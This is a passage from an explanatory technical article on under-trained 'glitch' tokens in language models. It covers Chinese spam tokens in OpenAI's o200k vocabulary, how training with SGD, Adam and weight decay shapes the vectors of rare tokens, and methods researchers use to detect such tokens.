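Among tokens with three or more Chinese characters, the polluted share ranged from 83.4% in OSCAR, a lightly processed corpus made from Common Crawl, to 0.5% in WuDao, which its developers had cleaned more carefully. In mC4 it was 25.4%, nearly all of it related to gambling. Most ordinary Chinese words have only one or two characters, so excluding shorter tokens gives long slogans more weight. The earlier paper's figure of 2.14% for mC4 was a share of all Chinese tokens, which probably explains much of the difference.

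The Common Crawl figures, from the February crawl of each year, use the same measure:

| Year | All polluted | Adult content | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.4% | 24.7% | 5.3% |
| 2022 | 61.9% | 54.5% | 1.1% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 55.9% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 34.8% | 28.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 38.0% | 30.5% | 0.7% |
| 2026 | 79.5% | 68.7% | 0.2% |

Adult content dominates every crawl in the audit, but o200k has twice as many gambling tokens as adult ones. The two are only roughly comparable, because the audit weights tokens by frequency and the o200k figures count each token once. Still, the difference may have arisen because OpenAI used older pages, or a filter that caught pornography more often than lottery advertising.

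A list of banned phrases would have been of limited help. The audit found 106,671 distinct polluted tokens in the eleven corpora, and 96.4% of them appeared in only one corpus. Some spam phrases are also made up of harmless parts. 菲律宾申博, an online gambling brand whose full name is one of GPT-4o's tokens, combines 菲律宾 ("Philippines") with 申博, which can mean "apply for a PhD". Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that mainstream Chinese internet services redirect searches for the full name to pages about PhD applications in the Philippines.

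The audit's method works less well for English. A pilot comparison of tokenizers with 150,000 tokens found 76,404 polluted tokens for Chinese and 413 for English. English spam usually consists of phrases with spaces, so BPE forms tokens only from single words such as "casino" or pieces of web addresses. The lower count therefore does not mean that English pages contain less spam.

### The weights of gpt-oss

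Outsiders could not examine GPT-4o's vectors, but in August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both use o200k with some extra tokens for formatting chats, which brings the vocabulary to 201,088 tokens. In September an independent researcher measured the norm, or length, of each token's embedding in gpt-oss. A vector's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has a norm of 5.

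About 936 tokens had very low norms, around 2. Most were reserved placeholders or bytes that do not occur in valid text, and had probably never appeared in training. Common English tokens such as " code" (244) and "The" (233) were at the high end. Among tokens with non-English characters, words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and Chinese slogans for pornography and lotteries had the highest norms, many between 195 and 214. Rumbelow and Watkins had found glitch tokens near the centroid in older models, but these Abkhaz and Chinese tokens were far from it.

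Critics pointed out that a high norm might reflect frequent use, a few large adjustments or the last stage of training, and that only experiments changing one factor at a time could separate these influences. The researcher had also assumed that training gradually shrank the embeddings of unused tokens. That depends on whether OpenAI applied such shrinking, known as weight decay, to the embeddings, and on whether the model uses separate input and output vectors.

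The second condition can be checked with the model card. One list of 201,088 vectors with 2,880 numbers each has about 579 million numbers, and OpenAI reports 1.16 billion for the input and output vectors together, so there must be two separate lists. The condition about weight decay is harder to check from outside, but it matters less for the spam. With weight decay, the embeddings of unused tokens would shrink together. Without it, they would keep their small random starting values. In both cases, the spam tokens should be among the 936 if gpt-oss had never trained on them. They are not, so some of its training text very probably contained them, though the amount can't be determined from the norms.

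GPT-5 has the same basic vocabulary, so the researcher could use the gpt-oss norms to choose test strings for it. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The answer was wrong but close in meaning, which suggests that the model had learned something about the token.

A larger test covered the Chinese tokens with the highest norms. The researcher asked GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models to translate each token and name its language, four times each. Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a control, always answered correctly. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. It identified phrases for opening a lottery account and for watching free videos, but none of the OpenAI models recognised several longer lottery slogans.

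Phrases that the models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448). GitHub hosts both spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block, and the models could have learned these tokens from either. The correlation is weak evidence that GitHub was the source, because a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too.

### Removed before training or trained on?

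Some observers suspect that OpenAI built the tokenizer from uncleaned text, removed the spam before training and never rechecked the vocabulary. This explanation resembles Maxwell's theory about " petertodd", and GPT-4o's mistakes support the observers' suspicion. If pages about a single actor had made up 0.5% of its Chinese training text, GPT-4o should have seen such tokens often enough to learn them, but it failed to repeat nearly half of the polluted ones. OpenAI filtered the training text of gpt-oss for harmful content, using filters it had already used for GPT-4o. These mainly targeted hazardous biological knowledge, so they may have let lottery slogans through.

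Another argument for removal comes from a test of ChatGPT published in November 2023, six months before GPT-4o, so it gives no evidence about the newer model. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training text, and the output contained little Chinese spam.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the spam was present in pre-training, when a model learns to continue text, but missing from the later stages that teach it to follow requests. In their tests, models tended to answer one polluted token with another, which suggests that the tokens had appeared together in the training data. But the later stages must also leave out many ordinary Chinese phrases, and GPT-4o repeats 96% of ordinary tokens correctly. Absence from those stages is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures.

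Users have also seen spam in the models' own output. In January 2026, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had written gambling phrases into messages and code. The post *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes lottery phrases that appeared where a model should have called another program. The thread *Is ChatGPT hacked?* lists several phrases from such output. One of them, a Chinese phrase meaning "platform general agent", is a single token in o200k.

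Training makes a model less likely to write tokens that never appear in the training text, so these reports suggest that some spam remained there. But the reports are hard to verify. One user in the last thread could not reproduce the fault after removing two settings. A reply to *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* claims that Google's Gemini and other companies' models also insert unrelated Chinese text, which would mean that o200k is not the only cause.

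Partial removal of the spam fits these observations better than complete removal or none. OpenAI may have filtered out most of the spam but left in some pages or lists of blocked phrases. Many of these tokens would then have appeared in the training data too rarely for the models to use them reliably, but often enough for the models to learn what some of them mean.

This remains a guess for GPT-4o, because the best evidence comes from later models. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, while gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. By then Cai's list had been on GitHub for several weeks, so gpt-oss could have learned some of the tokens from pages about the problem.

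## What training does to a token it rarely sees

Developers often fix a model's vocabulary before they finish preparing its training text. A later change to how the text is prepared, such as a new filter or extractor, can create a tokenizer-training mismatch, in which some strings have tokens but don't appear in the training text.

Comparing models that share a vocabulary but were trained on different text gives some idea of how training text affects rare tokens. Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens in each model that looked most likely to be under-trained and prompted the model to write them. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% even where it was the obvious next token.

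| Vocabulary | Model | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX, an open model, built its vocabulary from the Pile and trained the model on the same corpus. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has almost 18 times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. Even with matching text, GPT-NeoX still has some under-trained tokens, such as "FFIRMED", presumably a leftover piece of "AFFIRMED".

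### How one prediction changes the output vectors

A token's score is the dot product of its output vector with h, the hidden state that summarizes the text so far. The training program measures the model's error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves each vector a small step in the opposite direction.

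For correct token t, the error can also be written as −s(t) + log[exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(V))]. If token i's score rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate p(i), and the first term falls at the rate 1 if i is the correct token. Each number in the output vector affects the score in proportion to the matching number in h. The gradient on the output vector of token i is therefore:

- (p(i) − 1) × h if i came next
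- p(i) × h if another token came next

The correct token's vector moves towards h. All the others move away from it, in proportion to the probability the model had given them.

In the earlier example with three tokens, h was (2, 1) and the probabilities were about 88% for "mat", 12% for "dog" and 0.2% for "reception". Suppose "mat" comes next and the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is 0.1. The vectors then change as follows:

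| Token | Change in output vector |
|---|---|
| "mat" | (+0.0242, +0.0121) |
| "dog" | (−0.0238, −0.0119) |
| "reception" | (−0.0004, −0.0002) |

If "reception" had come next, its vector would have moved by (+0.1996, +0.0998), about 460 times as far as it moved in the opposite direction, so one occurrence can make up for hundreds of absences. The upward and downward pushes balance when the token's average predicted probability equals its frequency in the text. A token that never occurs gets only downward pushes, so its score keeps falling, but more and more slowly as its probability approaches zero.

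### Embeddings that nothing updates

Training processes text in batches, and each batch updates only the input embeddings of the tokens in it, as *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) notes. In *TIDE*, a study from Apple, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) calculated how unequal this makes the training. A token that appears on average once in every 120 million tokens gets about 1,660 updates when a model trains on 200 billion tokens. The most common tokens get at most about 12 million, over 7,000 times as many, because the paper's batches of 16,384 tokens give about 12 million training steps. The paper's own figure for these tokens is 1.66 billion updates, but it counts every occurrence, and many occurrences fall in the same batch.

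For a token that never occurs, only weight decay can change the embedding. At every step it multiplies each number by

1 − learning rate × decay

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, the embedding has 0.99997^100,000 of its starting length, or about 5%. The learning rate usually falls during training. If it fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero over those steps, about 22% would remain.

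Developers apply weight decay differently, and Land and Bartolo found the effects in the models' weights. The first version of OLMo used no decay on its embeddings, so unused ones would have kept their starting values. Version 1.7 used it, and the embeddings of its untrained tokens are close to zero. GPT-NeoX applied decay only to the weights in use at each step, which left unused embeddings small but clearly above zero.

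Jaiswal and colleagues tracked the embeddings of a billion-parameter model during training. The embeddings of common tokens kept growing, while those of rare tokens shrank. Weight decay probably shrank the rare tokens' embeddings, which received too few updates to offset it. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the shortage of updates, but a shortage alone would leave a vector where it was.

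This assumes separate lists of embeddings for input and output. GPT-2 uses one list for both, so the embedding of an unseen token does move during training. Every prediction of some other token pushes it away from h. When the unseen token appears in a prompt, the model's input is a vector that training has shaped only to make the token unlikely as output.

### How Adam changes the balance

The updates above are those of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, but most language models train with Adam. Adam divides the update to each number by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found that the average squared gradient on a token's vector is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its steps are therefore about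 100 times larger relative to its gradients.

But the extra size differs between upward and downward steps. Kar (2026) analysed this in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, using RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam. Suppose a token occurs in one batch in every 1,000, and that batch pushes the token's score up 999 times as hard as each other batch pushes it down. Under SGD, the pushes cancel.

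RMSProp divides each gradient by a running measure of recent gradient size, which the large upward gradient also increases. With a common memory setting of 0.95, the upward step is only about 4.5 times the learning rate. The running measure then shrinks with every batch that lacks the token. After about 300 such batches, it is so small that each weak downward gradient produces a step of almost one learning rate. The remaining 700 batches lower the score by about 700 learning rates, far more than the single occurrence raised it. The token's probability has to fall well below its true frequency before the upward and downward steps balance again.

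For a token that occurs at regular intervals, Kar derived a formula for the final probability as a share of the true frequency:

κ / [2 × (exp(κ/2) − 1)]

κ is the number of batches between occurrences multiplied by 1 minus the memory setting. The share is 77% when κ is 1, 22% when it is 5 and about 3% when it is 10. Lowering the learning rate does not change the share, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

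Kar also trained a small language model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, half of which never occurred in the training data. With Adam and a memory setting of 0.95, the model typically gave rare tokens about 7% of the probability that would have matched their frequency. A setting of 0.999 nearly removed the shortfall. The tokens that never occurred were roughly a million times less probable with Adam at 0.95 than with SGD.

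The theory covers only a single number added to each token's score, not the whole output vector, and the experiments used small artificial data sets. Kar notes that when batches contain millions of tokens, the effect is large only for extremely rare tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens and a setting of 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million, as many glitch tokens probably are.

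### A handful of occurrences

A rare token's vector is what remains of its random starting values plus a few updates, each reduced by the decay that came after it. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) divides the gradient on a rare token's output vector into "label hits", from the places where the token came next, and a "softmax background", the small pushes from everywhere else. Because the model gives a rare token very little probability, the label hits often dominate. The output vector is then close to a sum of the h vectors from the few passages where the token appeared.

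Take the builder from the earlier example, whose surname occurs only on a forum of angry customers. Suppose h has two numbers, one for how hostile the text is and one for how much it concerns building. (In a real model such features are spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers.) The name occurs three times, with h equal to (3, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 1). If its output vector starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and the model gives the name almost no probability, the vector becomes

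0.1 × (8, 4) = (0.8, 0.4)

The name's score is 2.8 in a new hostile passage with h = (3, 1) and 1.2 in a calm passage about building with h = (0, 3). Other things being equal, the model is now about five times as likely to write the name in the hostile passage as in the calm one. The whole difference comes from the three contexts, which contain no evidence that neighbours speak well of the builder. Semantic and sentiment drift can arise from ordinary training in this way.

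Similarly, when the model reads the name, the updates change the name's embedding in whatever direction makes the following words more probable. If those words are "scam" and "lawsuit", the embedding will tend to raise the probability of similar words elsewhere. *Context Staircase* (2026) found that embeddings first learn the simplest link between a token and what follows it, regardless of the surrounding words, and only later learn links that depend on more context. That study followed training as a whole rather than single rare tokens. If the same order holds for each token, a name seen a few times may acquire a hostile association without the model learning that the hostility is specific to one forum.

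Adam strengthens the effect of a few occurrences. With common settings, one occurrence after a long absence can move each number in the embedding by a total of about six times the learning rate, or 0.0018 at a learning rate of 0.0003. If the numbers started at around 0.02 and decay has left 5% of that, only 0.001 remains. A single occurrence late in training can therefore change the embedding by more than what remains of its starting values.

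The number of different contexts is what matters, and a token can occur many times in only a few. A model trained on the Minecraft script full of "@#&", for example, would have seen the token many times, but nearly always in the same context. More copies of the script would strengthen the token's association with that context but add no new ones.

### Why unused tokens end up together

Rare tokens all receive similar downward pushes, because they are absent from almost the same passages. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) showed the effect these pushes can have, starting with a word that never occurs and holding everything else in the model fixed.

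Suppose the training text produces only three values of h: (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The dot product of (−2, −1) with each of them is −5. Moving the unused word's vector in that direction therefore lowers its score in every context. The score keeps falling as the vector moves further, so the best position is infinitely far away. If the h vectors surrounded the origin, no direction would lower the score in every context, but Gao and colleagues argue that a standard rescaling step called layer normalisation makes this unlikely in practice.

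Real training is finite and weight decay shrinks the vectors, but the same reasoning applies approximately to words that occur rarely. Two such words get almost the same downward pushes, so their vectors drift towards each other whatever the words mean. Gao and colleagues found that nearly all the word vectors in a translation model had crowded into a narrow cone. They called this the representation degeneration problem, since words whose vectors point in similar directions are hard to tell apart.

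Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tracked how the crowding developed in a small language model. The rarest 20% of tokens separated from the rest first, and the others followed. When they froze the rare tokens' vectors at their starting values, a measure of how evenly all the vectors were spread (1 is perfectly even) rose from 0.29 to 0.74. The model also became much worse at predicting the rare tokens, because it could no longer learn them.

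Yu and colleagues got better results with a more selective change, weakening the pushes that drove rare tokens away from contexts where some other token came next. In a language-modelling test, the model's perplexity on rare tokens, a measure of how badly it predicts them, fell from 439 to 75, while its perplexity on frequent tokens hardly changed. The model also used 345 different rare tokens in the text it wrote, up from 91, compared with 300 in the human text. Much of the damage had evidently come from these pushes, not just from the shortage of examples.

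Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed that the cone comes partly from the Adam optimizer. Researchers used to explain it by the downward pushes alone, because each prediction pushes one vector towards h and thousands away from it. Under SGD, however, the changes sum to zero at every step, as they do in the "mat" example, so the average of all the vectors can't move. Adam divides the changes by different amounts for different tokens, so they no longer sum to zero. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk made Adam use the same divisor for all tokens, the average vector of a small GPT-2-style model had a length of 0.11, compared with 2.14 under ordinary Adam.

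That correction concerns the position of the whole cloud, and unused tokens can still cluster within it. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared 99 unused tokens with 100 random ones in four models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.78, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.24 among the unused tokens, and between 0.01 and 0.09 among the random ones. The effect was strongest in the model with the shortest embeddings.

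This similarity most likely comes from some shared push during training. Weight decay can't have produced it, because it shortens a vector without turning it. Independent random starting values wouldn't produce it, because in so many dimensions they are nearly at right angles to each other. The similarity may make the tokens harder to learn later. In the study's reasoning task, the model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 training steps when the symbols were adjectives and letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were unseen tokens.

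Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, gave each token in gpt-oss-120b a score that effectively measures the length of its output vector. The average was 9.95. Reserved entries that stand for no text scored about 0.63, and a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases scored about 0.87. By this measure the spam phrases look almost unused, which is puzzling because similar phrases have some of the longest input embeddings in gpt-oss.

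In ordinary pre-training, a model must predict nearly every token it reads, so the two lists should roughly agree on which tokens it has seen. Land and Bartolo mention one exception, control tokens that occur only in inputs. Perhaps the spam phrases appeared mostly where the model did not have to predict them, but no one has tested this. Miyashita calls the results preliminary and warns that a low score may only mean that a token is legitimately rare.

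### Where the odd tokens lie in GPT-2 and GPT-J

While sorting the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters of related words, Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the same odd strings, the glitch tokens, kept turning up nearest to the centres of unrelated clusters. They then measured each token's distance from the centroid of the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Average distance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
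| GPT-J | 1.003 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" 0.063, "EStreamFrame" 0.063 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.838 | " TheNitrome" 3.324, " RandomRedditor" 3.325 |
| GPT-2 small | 3.391 | " TheNitrome" 1.536, "quickShip" 1.535, "soDeliveryDate" 5.413 |

GPT-J fits the account best. It has separate lists, so the embeddings of unseen tokens should have kept their small starting values or shrunk further, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies at about 6% of the average distance. The 19 nearest tokens all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0635. Random starting vectors would produce such a narrow range, because the length of a vector of 4,096 random numbers varies by only about 1%. It is unclear from the distances how much of the smallness is due to decay and how much to the starting values.

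Being near the centroid also explains why these tokens appeared in so many clusters. In GPT-J, two unrelated ordinary tokens are about 1.42 apart, because each is about 1 from the centroid and their directions from it are roughly at right angles. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only about 1.005 from each of them. Another ordinary token is closer than that only if the angle between the two tokens' directions from the centroid is less than about 60 degrees. The glitch token therefore looks like a near neighbour of almost every token, though it is related to none of them. A commenter told Rumbelow and Watkins that mathematicians use the term hubness for the way a few points in high-dimensional spaces become the nearest neighbours of many others.

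GPT-2 XL shows the opposite pattern. The tokens nearest its centroid are common ones such as "'re", " It" and " That", and the odd strings are among the farthest. GPT-2 also uses its embeddings as output vectors, so downward pushes could have carried the unused tokens away from the rest. That doesn't explain why " TheNitrome" is one of the tokens nearest the centroid in GPT-2 small, which uses its embeddings the same way. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models may have started from different initial values. The theory predicts that unused tokens will bunch together, but it is much less specific about where the bunch will lie relative to the centroid.

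In GPT-2 small, the shop token "quickShip" is near the centroid, while "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity" and "isSpecialOrderable" are among the tokens farthest from it, though all four seem to come from the same kind of page. The difference may come from how BPE made them. "quickShip" is a piece of the longer token "quickShipAvailable" and would hardly ever have occurred alone. Other tokens near the centroid include the leftover pieces " TheNitrome" and " externalToEVA", and control characters that Land and Bartolo found to be untrained.

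The other three appear to be complete field names. If GPT-2's training data included some of these pages, the names appeared in it repeatedly, each time in the same block of code. Ordinary fragments such as "theless" and "lihood" also lie far out, and they occur in very predictable places, after "never" or "like". So GPT-2 small probably trained on the far tokens in a narrow range of contexts, and on the near ones hardly at all.

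## How models behave on under-trained tokens, and how such tokens are found

The position of a token's vectors does not show how a model behaves when it reads the token. After Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd strings near GPT-2's centroid, they asked several models to repeat them. Copying a short string is one of the easiest tasks for a language model, so a failure suggests a problem with the token. Most later methods for finding glitch tokens include a version of this test.

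### The repetition experiments of 2023

ChatGPT was hard to experiment on because OpenAI changed it almost daily and users could not adjust its settings. *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* therefore used davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, for its main test. The researchers asked the model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.

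A program compared the replies with the tokens, ignoring capitalization and quotation marks. This left a few thousand tokens that did not match, which the researchers gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asking it to repeat each list as accurately as possible. After they removed the tokens that ChatGPT reproduced, 374 remained. The search would have missed any token that only one of the two models mishandled.

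These included the 241 "merely confused" fragments, such as "bsite". The other 133 or so were "truly weird", and davinci-instruct-beta responded to them in several ways:

| Kind of response | Token | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| Substitution | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Substitution of another odd token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
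| Spelling out | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Claim of restricted access | several | "You are not authorized to access this information." |

The replies to " petertodd" were darker in tone than most. ChatGPT's errors were plainer. It usually stalled after the opening quotation mark, but it turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and " guiActiveUn" into "reception". It turned " Smartstocks" into "Followers" at first and into "406" a couple of weeks later, then began to stall on that token too.

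Some replies started correctly. GPT-3 turned "TPPStreamerBot" into "TPP practition" and "InstoreAndOnline" into "Institute" or "Inst unintention". Tokenization offers a simpler explanation for this than partial knowledge of the tokens' spelling. Neither token begins with a space, but the requests, as published, have a space before the string, so the tokenizer probably split off "TPP" or "Inst" as a separate, ordinary token. The model could then have copied that part and failed only on the rest.

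Rumbelow and Watkins tested 133 tokens with twelve wordings of the request and estimated that about 15% of the replies contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that GPT models can repeat without trouble. "slaught", "senal" and " volunte" also appeared, though less often. This did not happen with GPT-2 or GPT-J, and OpenAI has not published GPT-3's embeddings, so the cause is unknown. The crowding of rare tokens may have contributed. If their output vectors point in similar directions, raising the score of one also raises the scores of the others, and the model could output a fragment that had slightly more training instead.

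### Different replies at temperature 0

A program normally picks each new token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Lowering the temperature favours the most likely token, and at 0 the program always picks it, so the same request should always get the same reply. Yet at temperature 0, requests containing " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. When the researchers repeated the request that had produced "You're a jerk.", the model often replied that it didn't know what they were talking about.

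They guessed that rounding was the cause. Computers round the results of their calculations, and small differences in the order of operations can make a token's score 5.0001 in one run and 4.9999 in the next. This rarely matters, because the highest-scoring token is usually well ahead. But if the model has learned little about a token in the prompt, several continuations may be almost tied, and a rounding error can change which one is chosen and therefore all the text that follows. People familiar with GPT had told them that such errors were known but rare. The guess is plausible, but they did not test it.

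On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, but that strange replies were still easy to get, especially from the davinci-instruct model, in OpenAI's playground, a website where developers can try its models. The apparent patch had not fixed the older models with the same vocabulary.

### Copying from examples

GPT-2 and GPT-J are base models, which only continue text, so their failure to repeat a token on request is weak evidence of a problem with that token. GPT-2 XL responded to some requests with statements such as "You are now in the presence of the most powerful entity in the universe." Base models can also produce unrelated text like this after ordinary prompts.

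Rumbelow and Watkins therefore used a three-shot prompt, which gives three examples of the task before the real question. The examples were "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", each followed by an arrow and an exact copy. The prompt ended with one of 85 odd tokens and an arrow. For comparison, they ran the same test with 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Odd tokens copied, of 85 | Words copied, of 100 | Nonsense strings copied, of 100 |
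|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied all of the nonsense strings but only a fifth of the odd tokens. The tokenizer splits the nonsense strings into short, familiar pieces that a model can copy one by one. The models failed on the odd strings because the tokenizer encodes each one as a single token, not because the text was unfamiliar.

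It is less clear why GPT-2 XL did so much better than the other two. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that tokens closer to the centroid are harder to repeat, since GPT-2 XL's odd tokens lie far from it. GPT-J may instead have done worse because its tokenizer was mismatched with its training text, since GPT-J has about three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. That doesn't explain the result for GPT-2 small, which trained on the same corpus as GPT-2 XL, though GPT-2 small was also worse at copying ordinary words.

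### Finding suspects in the weights

Land and Bartolo wanted a method that would work on any open model without much manual searching. It has three steps.

The first is a check of the tokenizer. A program converts each token to text and then tokenizes that text. If a different token comes out, the program sets the original aside, because no ordinary text can produce it. It also sets aside tokens that contain only some of a character's bytes, since they are hard to put in a prompt.

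The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look. If a model has separate input and output vectors, the score is simply the length of the input embedding, because the embeddings of unused tokens usually stay small or shrink. In a model with a single list, the method compares each token with some that are known to be unused, such as placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text. It averages the vectors of these reference tokens to get a vector u, and scores each token's vector w by its cosine distance from u:

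distance = 1 − (w · u) / (|w| × |u|)

where |w| is the length of w. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose two placeholders have the vectors (−3, −1) and (−1, −1), so that u is (−2, −1). In the earlier example with three tokens, "mat" was (1, 1), "dog" was (1, −1) and "reception" was (−1, −1). Their distances from u are 1.95, 1.32 and 0.05, so "reception" is the obvious suspect.

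The third step is the test described in the last section, in which the model has to write each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. The first of its three prompts shows many identical examples of a device copying its input. The second asks an assistant what the token's string means, after an example in which the answer begins by repeating the string. The third only repeats the string. The model writes three tokens after each prompt, and the tested token passes if its probability reaches 1% at any point.

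Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo, whose developers gave them counts of how often each token occurred in training. The scores followed these counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo then prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Of these, 175 were in the 2% of tokens that the scores ranked as most suspicious, so testing only that 2% would have found about 92% of the confirmed tokens.

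These are some of the results for other models:

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 637 | 53 | 0.17% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Google's two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one has four times as many under-trained tokens, so the vocabulary alone does not determine which tokens are under-trained. Larger models do not always have fewer of them, since Llama 2 70B has slightly more confirmed under-trained tokens (32) than the 7B version.

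The 2% cutoff worked well for OLMo but is probably too strict for Qwen1.5. More than four-fifths of the Qwen1.5 tokens tested were under-trained, so there are likely to be others further down the ranking.

The prompts can also give misleading results. AI21's Jamba model has a marker for the start of a text, and its embedding shows that the model saw the marker often in training. Yet Jamba gave it a probability of about one in 100 million in the test, presumably because the model was never trained to predict it. Other models tend to answer in English, so they may translate a foreign token instead of copying it. A token can also pass because the prompts repeat it so many times, yet still cause errors in normal use. Land and Bartolo found that the embedding score sometimes predicted a token's behaviour better than the prompts did, and sometimes worse.

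### Closed models

Computing the embedding scores requires a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their main products. For these models, Land and Bartolo chose suspect tokens from the tokenizer or from open models with the same vocabulary. They hid the suspects in a list of "passwords" in Python code and asked the model to put each password on its own line, unchanged. They found that this prompt gave fewer false alarms than others. They also put a label in front of some suspects, partly so that the password would not start with a space. Models often drop a space after a quotation mark, even when the token is normal.

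All the tested OpenAI models that predate GPT-4o mishandled many of the suspected under-trained tokens in the GPT-4 vocabulary, such as "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative". They either produced different text and then failed to distinguish it from the input, or began repeating themselves. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary and fails on different input. The character 頃 appeared to make it end its reply, and text from Chinese lottery advertisements also caused errors.

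To find glitch tokens in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, the researchers looked for long tokens inside even longer ones, like "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a different tokenizer. This kind of test can confirm that a suspected token is a glitch token, but it cannot show that a model has none, because the researchers may have tried the wrong strings.

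### GlitchHunter and clusters of tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, examined seven models with three vocabularies, which contain 182,517 tokens in total. They asked each model to repeat each token, to spell it with hyphens and to give its length in characters. A token that failed any of the three tasks counted as a glitch token. They found 7,895 and sorted the replies by type. These are the shares for the repetition task in two OpenAI models:

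| Reply | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 53.2% | 72.4% |
| Repeating or querying the request | 24.4% | 23.9% |
| Spelling mistake | 12.8% | 1.9% |
| Unrelated word | 9.7% | 0.8% |
| Refusal | 0% | 1.0% |

Most failures were much less striking than the examples from 2023. Models usually responded to tokens made only of punctuation with random characters, so the large share of random-character responses mostly reflects how many of these tokens are in the vocabularies. Insults were too rare to need a category, although text-davinci-003 produced one in response to a string of question marks.

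The tests also show that old faults can persist in a new vocabulary. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which uses the GPT-4 vocabulary, still turned " davidjl" into "justice". It also spelled the newer token "PostalCodesNL" as "N-O-V-E-M-B-E-R".

Testing a whole vocabulary took several hours per model, so Li and colleagues developed a faster method, GlitchHunter. It relies on their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together among the embeddings:

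1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones.
2. A clustering program called the Leiden algorithm divides the network into groups of closely linked tokens.
3. GlitchHunter tests a random 5% of each group on the model and discards groups in which it finds no glitch tokens.
4. It builds a new network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until it has nothing left to discard.

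On eight open models, an average of 99.4% of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were on the researchers' own lists of glitch tokens. But it found only 63.2% of the tokens on those lists, from 45% for ChatGLM-6B to 80% for Vicuna-13B. Going by the times for each model, it took about 83 minutes on average, compared with 365 for a full test. (The paper's own average, 72 minutes, does not match its figures for the individual models.)

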